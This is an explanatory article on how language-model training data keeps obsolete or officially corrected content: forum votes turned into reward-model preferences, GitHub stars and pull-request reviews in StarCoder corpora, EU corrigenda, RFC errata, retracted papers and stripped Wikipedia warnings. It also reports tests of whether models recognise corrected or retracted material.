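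If many people independently recommend time.perf_counter(), their agreement is some evidence that it works. But copies of one person's answer add very little evidence, as with Lundblad's faulty code. Deduplication would help if it removed the copies and kept the independent recommendations.

Deduplication reduces the weight of widely copied obsolete advice to some extent. Suppose 400 websites carry identical copies of a page with an answer recommending the obsolete time.clock(), while 40 people have written their own tutorials recommending time.perf_counter(). Deduplication reduces the 400 copies to one document but keeps all 40 tutorials because their wording differs.

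Deduplication can leave official corrections underrepresented in the same way. A warning that a function is unsafe may appear word for word on hundreds of pages, because people quote such notices exactly. If those pages contain little else, deduplication reduces them to one. Old tutorials that recommend the function are each worded differently, so they stay. Deduplication treats repeated text the same whether people copied it because they had checked it, because it was official or because copying was easy.

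Meta's rule for Llama 3 works on single lines, which creates a further problem for code. The standard way to do something in one line may appear on thousands of pages and a mistaken version on only three, so a strict line filter would remove the standard version and keep the mistake. Meta processed pages with code separately to preserve their structure, which may have prevented some of these removals.

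Developers often remove duplicates from their data and then repeat some sources deliberately. To train models on the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues repeated some sources up to six times during a trillion tokens of training. They gave more weight to large sources that had produced better models in small trials, and assumed that the smaller sources were good. How often a claim appears in training therefore depends partly on its source, and much less on how many people agreed with it.

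### Turning votes into preferences

Votes have had a second use, as examples of which answers people prefer. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained models on such examples before showing them the smaller and more expensive sets of comparisons that paid workers make. They gave each Stack Exchange answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

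Answers with negative votes got −1. Because the score is logarithmic, each doubling of the votes adds about one point, so acceptance is worth about as much as doubling the votes. In the invented thread, the obsolete answer gets log₂(413) ≈ 8.7, which rounds to 9. The accepted answer gets log₂(38) ≈ 5.2, which rounds to 5, plus 1 for acceptance, so the obsolete answer still scores higher, 9 to 6. The researchers found that simple good-or-bad labels worked better than ranked scores at this stage, so the model wasn't given even the size of that gap.

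The researchers also used Reddit and Wikipedia. When someone vandalises a Wikipedia article, another editor usually reverts the change, and the researchers treated the restored text as better than the vandalised version. A revert is closer to a check than an upvote is, since an editor looked at a particular change and rejected it. But most vandalism is obvious, so these examples probably teach a model more about recognising damage than about finding subtle errors.

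The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which uses Reddit comments, corrects for the advantage of posting early by including a pair of comments only if the higher-scoring comment is also the newer one.

| Pair of answers | Preferred by score alone | With the rule on posting time |
|---|---|---|
| time.clock() (412) and timeit (37) | time.clock() | Pair left out |
| time.clock() (412) and datetime (−2) | time.clock() | Pair left out |
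| timeit (37) and datetime (−2) | timeit | timeit |

The obsolete answer is no longer ranked above any other answer, but nothing in the dataset shows that it is obsolete. The rule accounts for early exposure, but not for voters who copy each other or for votes cast before Python changed.

Votes were still used as preference data in 2025. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked on Alibaba's Qwen language models, collected about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange. For each question, they randomly picked two answers with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on these pairs.

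They had first compared Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, using 800,000 pairs from each. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored 72.5 on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two responses, against 60.7 for Reddit and 60.9 for Quora. A model trained only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site scored 75.0. Votes seem to carry more useful information on a site where people ask for working solutions than on a general discussion site.

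### What a reward model learns from a pair

A reward model takes a question and an answer and produces a number, the reward r. The usual training method turns the difference between two rewards into a probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

loss = −log P(the higher-scoring answer is preferred)

In the example pair, time.clock() has 412 votes and timeit has 37. If the model gives both the same reward, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If it puts time.clock() one point ahead, the loss falls to 0.31. If it puts timeit, the better advice today, one point ahead, the loss rises to 1.31. Training on this pair therefore raises the reward for the obsolete answer.

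The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 5 and 4 for two answers to the same question give the same loss as rewards of −5 and −6. The loss therefore doesn't require a reward model to represent that one question has a thoroughly tested answer while another has only two guesses. A model might learn some of this anyway, because the same model has to handle millions of questions.

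When developers train a language model with a reward model, the language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the reward model scores them. Training makes the answers that score above average more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the reward model learned from forum votes, the language model learns to write answers that forum users would upvote.

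Correctness often helps make an answer popular, but so does length. Early in training, Wang and colleagues' model picked the answer voters preferred 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one, so the model relied on length more than the voters did. With more data, its accuracy rose steadily when voters preferred the shorter answer and stayed about the same when they preferred the longer one, so it was also learning other reasons for votes.

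These reasons seem to include accuracy. The researchers tested whether their models could spot factual errors deliberately added to a response. Models of all sizes got better at this as they trained on more votes, although the forum pairs had no labels for factual errors. This is good evidence that a model can learn something about correctness from votes, probably by combining them with what it learned in pretraining.

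The advantage was less clear once developers had other preference data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter models on three existing datasets, with and without first training them on votes. With the smallest dataset, of about 7,000 comparisons, training on votes raised accuracy at spotting inserted errors from 81.0% to 82.2%. With the two larger datasets, accuracy fell slightly, from 80.2% to 79.5% and from 85.7% to 84.5%. Results on many other tests, including mathematics and code, improved, and the team reported gains of 4% to 8% in internal evaluations after using the model to train a language model.

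Reward models can also fail on answers unlike those in the forum. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* reports that a model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes scored irrelevant answers taken from related questions above AI-written answers based on relevant evidence. A likely reason is that both answers in a forum pair usually address the question, so the model can predict the votes without checking relevance. The problem went away when the researchers added comparisons designed to teach principles such as relevance directly.

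More votes or a larger model would not fix the time.clock() case. Hundreds of people upvoted that answer, so a reward model that predicts votes perfectly will give it a high reward. Its training data does not separate votes cast before Python 3.8 from those cast after, and the pair does not include the comment that explains the problem.

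## GitHub stars and code review in code corpora

Language models also learn programming from code itself, much of it from GitHub. Programmers there keep each project in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change. GitHub users star whole repositories instead of voting on individual functions, and they review changes before adding them to a project.

### What a star, a comment, an approval and a merge attest

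Suppose a web library has 2,300 stars. A contributor opens a pull request (a proposed change to the project) that adds a function to calculate how many pages a list of search results will fill. The function's first version divides the number of results by the number per page and rounds down.

| Mark | In the example | What it attests |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 2,300 users starred the library | Many people liked the project or wanted to find it again |
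| Review comment | "101 results at 10 per page need 11 pages, not 10" | Someone read this code and found a specific fault |
| Approval | The contributor rounds up instead, and the reviewer approves | Someone judged this version good enough, perhaps without running it |
| Merge | A maintainer adds the function to the library | Someone in charge of the project accepted the change |

The review comment is the most informative of these signals because it gives an example that anyone can check. A merge often follows an approval, but on many projects maintainers can merge their own changes without one. A star is barely evidence of vetting, since people can star a project without reading its code.

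A corpus of finished files contains none of these marks. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) took StarCoder 2's source files from the latest version of each repository's main branch, which is normally the project's official version. In the example, such a corpus would contain the function that rounds up, but not the version that rounds down or the reviewer's reason for rejecting it. The text would be the same if the contributor had uploaded the correct function without review.

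Even the latest version of a repository can contain old code, because programmers copy files from other projects and don't always update them. *Model See, Model Do* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 17% of the files in The Stack v2, the code collection used to train StarCoder 2, are copies for which a newer version exists. About 17% of those newer versions are bug fixes, so roughly 3% of all the files are missing an available bug fix.

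### The SantaCoder star filter

Some early developers of code models used stars as a sign of quality and left out repositories with few of them. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SantaCoder*, tested this practice for BigCode, the open research collaboration that later built StarCoder and StarCoder 2. They trained models on Python, Java and JavaScript, with and without a filter that kept only files from repositories with at least five stars. Each model had 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 118 billion tokens.

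| | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (GB) | 75.6 → 26.6 | 110 → 35.8 | 82.7 → 20.8 |
| HumanEval, solved within 100 tries | 36% → 31% | 35% → 30% | 33% → 30% |
| MBPP, solved within 100 tries | 67% → 63% | 54% → 49% | 64% → 59% |
| Missing line restored exactly | 42% → 37% | 64% → 54% | 61% → 57% |

In HumanEval and MBPP, a model writes a short function to match a description, and automatic tests check whether it works. The filter lowered every score in the table. It also lowered first-try success rates, which in Python fell from 12% to 10% on HumanEval and from 27% to 24% on MBPP.

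Ben Allal and colleagues found that the HumanEval results diverged early in training, probably too early for a shortage of data to be the cause. The filter removed 69% of the text, so training on the filtered data repeated each file about three times as often to reach 118 billion tokens. But at three or four characters per token, the filtered files would have lasted for about the first fifth of training before any had to be repeated. Removing data also didn't always hurt. Another filter, which dropped files with almost no comments or far too many, cut the JavaScript data to 57.5 GB, and the HumanEval score rose from 33% to 35%.

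Stars may measure popularity rather than quality. That would explain why the filter didn't help, but not why it did harm. If stars were unrelated to code's usefulness for training, the filter would have left roughly a random sample, and the early results should have been about the same.

A loss of variety fits the results better. More than 40% of the files came from repositories with no stars. Those repositories probably include many exercises and small scripts, which resemble the short functions in the benchmarks more than code from a large framework does. The filter may have removed the most useful training data for these tests.

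The star-filtered model did slightly better only at writing descriptions of Python functions. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of Python in its training data, which rose from 28% to 32%, though its Python coding scores still dropped. None of these tests measured whether starred projects have fewer bugs, so stars could still be a weak sign of quality even if they are a poor way to choose training data.

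### Star counts as a label

BigCode's next model, StarCoder, kept the repositories with few stars and put the star count into the text. In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) placed a label before the code giving the star count as one of five ranges (0, 1–10, 10–100, 100–1000 or 1000+). Using ranges kept the model from overfitting to exact counts. Each file had a 20% chance of getting the label, so that the model would also work without it. The repository name and file name were each added independently with the same probability, so about half of the files had none of the three (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

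The model learns what code with each label tends to look like, as it does with a score placed before an answer. A user who puts the top label before a request might get code in the style of popular projects, but the SantaCoder results give little reason to expect this code to work more often.

StarCoder 2 no longer has the star label, but its developers used stars when they removed duplicates. They grouped similar files and kept the one from the repository with the most stars and forks (copies of a project under other accounts). The date of the latest change only broke ties. Two versions of a file that differ by a one-line fix would usually be similar enough to fall into the same group. If a popular project copied a file before a bug was fixed in the less popular original project, this rule would keep the version with the bug.

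### Reviews as training text

StarCoder's training data also included 54 GB of conversations from pull requests and issues (mostly bug reports and feature requests). It also had 7.7 million commits, the saved steps in a project's history, each given as the old code, the author's message and the new code. A commit with the message "Round up so the last page isn't lost" would show both versions of the example function and which one replaced the other, but not whether anyone besides the author had checked the change.

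StarCoder 2 replaced commits with full pull requests, including the discussion and the code changes after each round of review. The text includes the state of each review, such as approved or rejected, and the line each comment refers to. If the pull request was closed, the text ends with a note of the closure and whether the change was merged. In this format, the example would show the faulty function, the reviewer's objection, the corrected function and the approval, in that order.

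Lozhkov and colleagues started with about 300 million pull requests and kept 3.3 million, which made up 2% to 3% of StarCoder 2's unique training tokens. They removed every pull request that nobody had approved or merged. The training data therefore contains rejected code mainly when the contributor went on to improve it, so the model has little chance to learn which changes fail review altogether.

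They also removed general comments of fewer than 20 characters, which would include "Looks good to me", but kept short comments made as part of a formal review. Most of the training used sequences of about 4,000 tokens, while a pull request could run to 25,000, so an objection and its correction in a long pull request might not appear in the same sequence.

Lozhkov and colleagues asked the 15-billion-parameter version of StarCoder 2 to fix functions with subtle bugs in six programming languages. Given a plain instruction, it fixed 22.0% on the first try. It fixed 38.7% when the task was presented as an online discussion, with the faulty function in the first post and the beginning of a corrected one in the reply. The original StarCoder base model had improved from 12.1% to 26.7% when the task was formatted as a commit. They concluded that pull requests are a viable alternative to commits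 as training data.

This is weak evidence for the value of reviews. The successful prompt imitated an issue or a Stack Overflow thread, not a pull request, and the two models differed in much more than their review data. The prompt also included "Upvotes: 100" after the faulty function, and the comparison can't isolate any effect this had. On a Python editing test with detailed instructions, the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder 2 scored 43% and the older model of that size scored 38%, but the 7-billion-parameter version scored 35% and its predecessor scored 41%.

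Outsiders know little about how newer models use code reviews. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that only two of the 50 best models on one coding leaderboard in October 2025 had public training data, and both were versions of StarCoder 2.

### Bugs that programmers had already fixed

When programmers fix a bug, they show that the earlier code was wrong. If a model learned this from its training data, it should write the fixed version more often than the old one.

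Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, tested Codex, the OpenAI model that GitHub's Copilot assistant used at the time, on 16,899 single-statement bugs from open-source Java projects. They gave Codex the code before each faulty statement and had it write what came next. The largest version wrote the known bug 4,452 times, the known fix 2,267 times and something else 10,180 times. Programmers had fixed all of these bugs by February 2019, before OpenAI collected the training data.

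Every test case comes from a place where a human programmer made a mistake. A model that writes the most typical continuation will repeat many of those mistakes, even if it has never seen the project. The ratio of two bugs to one fix therefore applies to places where programmers easily make mistakes, and is weak evidence about code in general.

Codex also gave about the same probability to the bugs it wrote as to the fixes, so its confidence would not have helped a programmer tell them apart. One would expect this if the training text didn't mark which version was wrong.

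The researchers then had another model write a comment based on the correct code, and they placed it before the statement. With the comment, the largest Codex model wrote 5,149 fixes and 5,329 bugs. The comment gave Codex a hint about the right answer, much as a reviewer might. This suggests that an explanation next to the code can help when it is in the model's prompt.

Later tests found a similar problem in newer models. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the code that came before each of 546 historical Java bugs, then compared the next line each model wrote with the faulty and fixed versions. GPT-4o wrote the exact fix 151 times and the exact bug 152 times. It did better on ordinary lines from the same projects, matching the correct line 183 times out of 546. GPT-4o may have memorised some of these cases, because the bugs come from Defects4J,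 a dataset researchers have used widely for years.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues checked how much of this comes from copying. They searched The Stack v2 for the faulty and fixed versions of the code from the same 16,899 bugs that Jesse and colleagues used, then measured which version StarCoder 2 gave a higher probability per token.

| Found in The Stack v2 | Pairs of bug and fix | How often the 7-billion-parameter model favoured the fix |
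|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 62% |
| Neither version | 11,286 | 57% |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 51% |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 44% |

The model's preference followed what was in the corpus, though the differences were modest. A second measure, which used only the least probable token in each version, favoured the fix in 68% to 78% of pairs, depending on the group. Al-Kaswan and colleagues took this as a sign that the model "knows" the fix is better. But this measure favoured the fix most when the corpus contained only the bug, so it may partly reflect some other difference between bugs and fixes.

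The models generated the bug more often than the fix in all four groups. They did so most often when the corpus contained only the bug, and including only the fix helped little. Copying makes the problem worse, but removing every outdated file would not solve it, because the models also generated bugs when the corpus contained neither version.

Bugs that last longer have more time to spread. When the corpus contained only the bug, programmers had made an average of 14,152 commits before fixing it, compared with 6,169 across all pairs of bugs and fixes.

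StarCoder 2 repeated these bugs even though its training data included pull requests. Probably few of those pull requests dealt with the same lines, so more review data might still help.

### Approvals from AI reviewers

An approval in older training data usually means that a person accepted the change. AI systems can now review code too, so a newer approval may mean that a model checked the code, or that a person approved it after reading a model's summary.

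An approval is stronger evidence that code is sound when the reviewer approves less faulty code. Suppose a human reviewer approves 95% of sound changes and 50% of faulty ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that a change is sound by 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9. An AI reviewer that misses the same faults as the AI that wrote the code might approve 95% of sound changes and 90% of faulty ones, which would multiply the odds by only 1.06. A stricter AI reviewer that approved 95% of sound changes but only 10% of faulty ones would multiply them by 9.5. The rates are illustrative, but approvals from all three reviewers would look the same in the corpus.

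Guo and colleagues tried something close to the second case by having models write several versions of a line and then choose the best one. This made the results more consistent but did not significantly reduce errors. The models were GPT-4o and older or smaller ones, and today's models may be much better at finding mistakes, especially in code a different model wrote.

BigCode's developers treated automated comments as noise. For StarCoder, they searched usernames for typical bot names and removed 17% of all events in issues and pull requests. This works for openly automated accounts, but it would miss an AI-written review that someone posts under their own name. StarCoder 2 replaced usernames with numbered placeholders, which would also hide that an approval came from an AI account.

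## Errata, corrigenda and retractions in training data

Errata, corrigenda and retraction notices usually leave the original in place, whereas a programmer's bug fix replaces the old file in the project's official version. An EU corrigendum, for example, gives the replacement wording but does not change the first printing of an act in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The RFC Editor, which publishes internet standards, lists errata separately from the standards themselves.

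Keeping the original lets people check what a text said on a given date, but it makes corrections easy to lose. A developer who downloads an act does not get its corrigendum with it. Even if a corpus contains both, they may appear far apart in training, and an instruction to read "two years" for "one year" in Article 9 means little without the article. People also quote the original on their own websites before the correction appears, and most of those copies never change.

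An official correction such as a corrigendum is more informative than a vote because it identifies the wrong words and supplies the right ones, while a downvote shows only that someone disliked an answer.

### Corrected errors in four datasets

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) searched four public datasets for text that an official body or a journal had corrected or withdrawn.

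| Dataset | What Gracia searched for | Found in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| EurlexResources, a collection of EU acts | 2,082 faulty passages | 1,989 (95.5%) |
| FineWeb-2, web pages in French and Italian | 1,764 faulty passages from EU acts | at least 124 (7.0%) |
| A sample of FineWeb, web pages in English | 2,321 faulty passages from internet standards | at least 60 (2.6%) |
| peS2o, scientific papers | 38,422 retracted papers | about 12,200 (32%) |

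EurlexResources has by far the highest rate because it contains whole acts, including any errors in them. The web datasets contain an error only if someone quoted the passage it appears in.

For EU law, Gracia used corrigenda that changed only the French, Italian or English version of an act. The 2,082 passages are those where a text search could distinguish the faulty wording from the corrected wording. Gracia found no corrigenda among 337,204 documents in three of the dataset's files, so the high rate would be expected if the developers had simply collected the acts as first published. The exact figure depends on a search rule that Gracia revised after the original was right in only 24 of 30 test cases. The revised rule was right in all 30 cases of a new sample.

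Many of the errors are trivial. In a random sample of 100, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a provision. Scope is the most debatable category, and without it the number falls to 20. Two examples from acts still in force are serious enough to matter in practice:

- The French version of Article 9(b) of Directive 2002/15/EC, on working time in road transport, told employers to keep records for "at least one year". The corrected text says two.
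- The Italian version of Article 7 of Directive 96/9/EC, on the legal protection of databases, referred to investment in obtaining, verifying *and* presenting the contents. The corrected text has *or*, so investment in one of the three can be enough.

Each corrigendum changed only one language version of an act, so the other versions were presumably already correct. A multilingual model's training data may therefore contain the correct rule in English and the faulty one in French, with nothing to indicate which is wrong.

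Of the 124 errors that Gracia found on French and Italian web pages, 113 appeared outside EU websites. Even if the EU rewrote its own pages, those copies would remain.

Some of the errors from internet standards reverse a rule or change a value. The original text of RFC 3390, on how much data a computer may send at the start of a connection, allowed a "larger" amount instead of a "smaller" one. RFC 1534 gave the number of a message field in DHCP, the system that assigns addresses to devices on a network, as 51 instead of 53. The number 51 belongs to a different field, so a program that followed the original text would read the wrong one.

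Only 2 of the 60 errata also had their corrected wording on a page collected after someone reported the error. The sample is about 1/150 of the English FineWeb corpus, so the full corpus probably contains more of both versions. Gracia counted pages collected more than a month after the report. Counting from each erratum's last update instead leaves only 2 of the 60, mostly because a 2019 migration of the errata list updated many old entries. The choice of date affects whether the copies count as outliving the correction, but the faulty text is in the corpus either way.

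### Retracted papers in peS2o

peS2o supplies the scientific papers in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. Gracia matched retracted papers to it by title and year and found about one in three of those searched for, and nearly half of those in health and biology. In a sample of 145, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction of 115 of them (79%). The matching rule had failed its first check, with 25 of 30 cases right, but it was right in 145 of 150 new cases.

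A retraction doesn't always mean that the findings are false. Among the matched papers, the notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, fake papers or manipulated peer review for 22%, problems with images for 17%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. A plagiarised paper may report sound results. A corpus without the notice lacks both the warning and the reason for the retraction, which a reader would need to judge how much of the paper to discard.

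Later papers can also carry a retracted finding into future corpora. Gracia drew a random sample of retracted papers and checked 397 of them in OpenAlex, an open database of scientific publications. Other works had cited 212 of them (53%) a year or more after the retraction. Most had few such citations (the median was one), but a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 citations. Gracia could confirm only 24 citations by reading them, too few to estimate a rate. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted results.

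### What happens to Wikipedia's warning banners

Wikipedia keeps many of its warnings on the same page as the text they concern, so they should be easier to preserve than a corrigendum. Editors add them with templates, which are short codes in the page's source that readers see as a banner or a note such as "citation needed". A banner may warn that an article has no sources, that its accuracy is disputed or that it may be a hoax.

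The software that turns Wikipedia into training text usually removes the templates that editors use to flag errors. One common tool, mwparserfromhell, has a cleaning function that is documented as returning text "without unprintable code such as templates". Škorić and Palma (2026) used this tool in *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* to prepare Wikipedia text in seven South Slavic languages. They kept a short list of templates, such as those for poems and quotations, and discarded all others, along with footnotes, editors' hidden comments and reference sections.

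A corpus built from finished web pages instead of their source can still lose the warnings. Hugging Face's *FineWiki*, made from 325 language versions of Wikipedia in August 2025, filters out message boxes, menus and other navigation, and most reference sections. But it keeps the original source, where available, in a separate field, so a developer could still recover the warnings.

Without its warning banner, a Wikipedia article offers few simple clues that editors doubted it. In *Wiki-Reliability*, Wong, Redi and Saez-Trumper (2021) paired versions of English Wikipedia articles that had a warning with later versions from which editors had removed it. They found 6,946 pairs for disputed accuracy and 1,398 for suspected hoaxes. They trained classifiers to tell the two versions apart from statistics such as the number of links and references. The best classifier was right 62% of the time,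 against 50% for guessing, even though editors had often changed the article before removing the banner. A simple classifier that used the article's words gave promising results, so a language model might pick up more.

The placement of a retraction warning matters. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. These citations stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years, counting a citation as corrected only if editors removed it or put a warning in the main text.

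RetractionBot, an automated program, also flags retracted papers, mainly in the reference section. Citations with its flag were corrected faster, so the flag probably alerts editors. But if a developer copies the page before an editor acts, cleaning removes the flag and keeps the sentence that relies on the retracted paper. Shi and colleagues counted a "better source needed" template beside the claim as a correction, but cleaning would remove that too. It would keep a sentence in the article saying that the journal withdrew the study, because that sentence is ordinary text.

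Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia data, released a more detailed version of the English and French articles in May 2026. The company says in *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face* that most developers lose references and revision data when they flatten articles into text. Its dataset keeps both and adds scores for how likely an edit is to be reverted and how risky its references are. Machine-learning models produce these scores, which predict what editors would object to and do not replace the editors' own warnings.

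### What models answer about corrected passages

Models do not necessarily repeat errors found in a corpus, so Gracia tested five models from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba with 59 questions about serious corrections to EU law. The original and corrected texts give different answers to each question, and the models answered without access to documents.

Of the 295 answers, 127 committed to either the faulty or the corrected version, and 57 of these (45%) gave the faulty one. The uncertainty range is wide, from 31% to 60%, because every model answered the same 59 questions. The faulty share was 53% for corrections of scope and 32% for the rest. Larger models did no better. For instance, all five models answered that one test with simulant D2, a stand-in for fatty food, was optional for plastic packaging. The original Regulation 10/2011 says this, but the corrected text makes it mandatory.

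A model that picked one of the two versions at random would give the faulty one half the time, so 45% is close to chance. Only one answer in 295 said explicitly that the model did not know. Gracia's short prompt pushed the models to answer, which may explain some of this. The test also had no comparable questions about passages that never needed correction, so it can't show whether the models do worse on corrected provisions than on other obscure points of law.

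Gracia then showed the same models both versions of each passage and asked which was correct and applied. The prompts came in three forms, each with the two passages in both orders:

| Information in the prompt | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| The two passages | 53.4% |
| The passages and the name of the act | 53.4% |
| The passages, the act, their dates and a label saying which came from the corrigendum | 92.9% |

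Without labels, the models' choices depended mostly on the order of the passages. The four larger models chose the second passage 82% to 95% of the time. A model that always did so would choose the corrected version half the time, since each version comes second once. The larger models chose the same version in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs.

With the labels, these four models chose the corrected version 99% to 100% of the time and gave the same answer in both orders for 235 of 236 pairs. Mistral 7B, the smallest model, chose it 65% of the time. The labelled task is easy because the prompt identifies which passage comes from a corrigendum. Still, the results show that the larger models understood what a corrigendum does and, without the labels, lacked only the information about which version was corrected.

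Measured by resolution, the models barely separated right from wrong without the label but did so almost perfectly with it. Dataset developers could collect much of this information automatically, because EUR-Lex links acts to their corrigenda, the RFC Editor publishes machine-readable errata and Crossref, which registers scientific papers, provides retraction data. But Gracia put the labels in the prompt, and disclaimers in training text may work differently.

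### The missing link from dataset to answer

If training on faulty text makes models repeat it, a model trained on EU acts should favour the faulty wording more than the same model before that training. Gracia tested this with a legal version of XLM-RoBERTa, a model that learns to fill in hidden words. Its extra training data included EurlexResources. The test hides each token of a passage in turn and adds up how well the model predicts it from the rest:

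score(x) = log p(x₁ | the other tokens) + … + log p(xₙ | the other tokens)

Gracia had predicted that the legal model would prefer the faulty version at least five percentage points more often than the base model. Over 1,602 pairs of passages, the legal model preferred it 53.0% of the time and the base model 54.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. A second version of the score, averaged per token, even moved 4.1 points in the opposite direction. The base model's training data may already have included some of the acts from the web, which would make any effect of further training harder to detect. The study shows that the errors are in the datasets and that models sometimes give the same wrong answers, but not that the errors in the datasets cause those answers.

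There are other reasons for caution. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the questions and made the classifications and judgments, and other sessions of Claude checked them. Gracia had planned to have a lawyer review how serious the corrections were, but instead used ChatGPT and Gemini, which could see Claude's classifications. A law student reviewed the legal examples and six model answers. Six quality checks failed during the study. Two of them were for an attempt to measure how widely errors spread on the web, which Gracia abandoned in favour of a minimum count. Gracia also has a commercial interest in the problem as a co-founder of Loxyn, which develops the measurement tool and knowledge software for businesses.

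Gracia registered the plans for each step in advance and published the failed checks and the predictions that turned out wrong, so it is easier to judge which figures to trust. The count for EurlexResources is probably the most reliable, because anyone can repeat a text search. The severity ratings and the 45% figure depend more on Claude's judgment.

### Whether models recognise retracted papers

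Models may learn about a retraction from news reports or other papers even if the article in their training data has no notice. In a 2025 experiment, Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT evaluate 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the articles got relatively high scores, according to the University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*. In The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, Thelwall explained that the researchers deliberately did not ask about retraction because ordinary users would not. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT lacked the information or had it but didn't mention it.

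*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models, running offline, on the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

| Model | Recognised as retracted | Described as not retracted |
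|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) | 88% |

All three models recognised the same 14 articles, far more than the 0.5 expected if their answers were unrelated, which suggests that they had learned about these retractions from overlapping training data. All three missed 125 articles. When a model recognised an article, the details it gave were often wrong. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a well-known paper on superconductivity to fabricated data, while the journal's notice referred to misreported materials, measurements and data processing.

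The test may underestimate what the models had learned. They often replied that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, as if Thelwall had asked them only to look for a notice in the pasted text. But three articles in the comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and models given the full text recognised them as retracted in eight of nine cases.

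The models very rarely claimed that an article had been retracted when it had not. For 34,070 unretracted articles, they made 28 false claims of retraction from titles and abstracts and gave 48,803 correct answers. With the full text, they made 55 false claims. Some false claims came with invented notices that gave a journal, an issue number and a detailed account of plagiarism.

The three models together labeled about 15% of the retracted articles and 0.06% of the others as retracted, so a "retracted" answer raises the odds of retraction by a factor of roughly 260. A "not retracted" answer multiplies those odds by about 0.85, which is hardly any reassurance. A user who wants to know whether a paper is safe to cite would mostly get "not retracted".

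The low false-alarm rate also depends on which unretracted articles were used for comparison. Thelwall took them from eight journals in different fields, and few would have had any link to a scandal. Metze and colleagues made the task harder by using papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, they gave 21 chatbots a list of 50 Boldt papers that had been retracted, 50 of his that were still valid, and 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt.

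On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly described almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, but only about 4.5% of the papers by the others, so they seem to have judged partly by the author. For Boldt's papers, the answer "retracted" multiplied the odds that a paper really was retracted by less than 0.5 / 0.18 ≈ 2.8, compared with about 260 in Thelwall's test.

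Three months later, some of the chatbots gave vaguer answers, saying for example that a paper was "worth double-checking". Metze considered such answers useless in practice. They would help if the chatbots gave them more often for retracted papers than for valid ones by the same author.

### Models that can search the web

A system that looks up a paper while answering can find a correction or retraction notice that was missing from its training data. Whether the user learns of the notice depends on which copy of the paper the system retrieves and whether it passes the warning on.

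Hammer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. They chose the ten most cited retracted papers and five very recent retractions. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary, and asked whether the paper had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers, while Claude did so for 7.

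None of the three research tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, got all five right for any paper. In overviews and lists of articles, SciSpace included a retracted paper without a warning in 8 of 15 cases, and ChatGPT 5 did so in 3. Hammer and colleagues suggest that some research tools use databases that are slow to record retractions. They scored strictly, counting "heavily criticized" as a wrong answer when the paper had been retracted. The tools are also now more than a year old.

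In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots which study had reached the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers. It mentioned a retraction in about half of all 93 answers, explaining the reason each time and advising caution. Grok 3 mentioned a retraction in 32 answers. DeepSeek-V3 never did, but it rarely found the papers and invented references in 82 answers.

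A tool that checks publishers' websites can still miss a retraction when the user supplies the paper. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay found that several search assistants flagged a well-publicised retraction, but described uploaded PDFs as a blind spot. Like an old copy in a training corpus, a PDF downloaded before the retraction contains no notice, so the tool has to look the paper up again.

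*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for AI research systems that would reward them for making this check:

score = 1 − (retracted works cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

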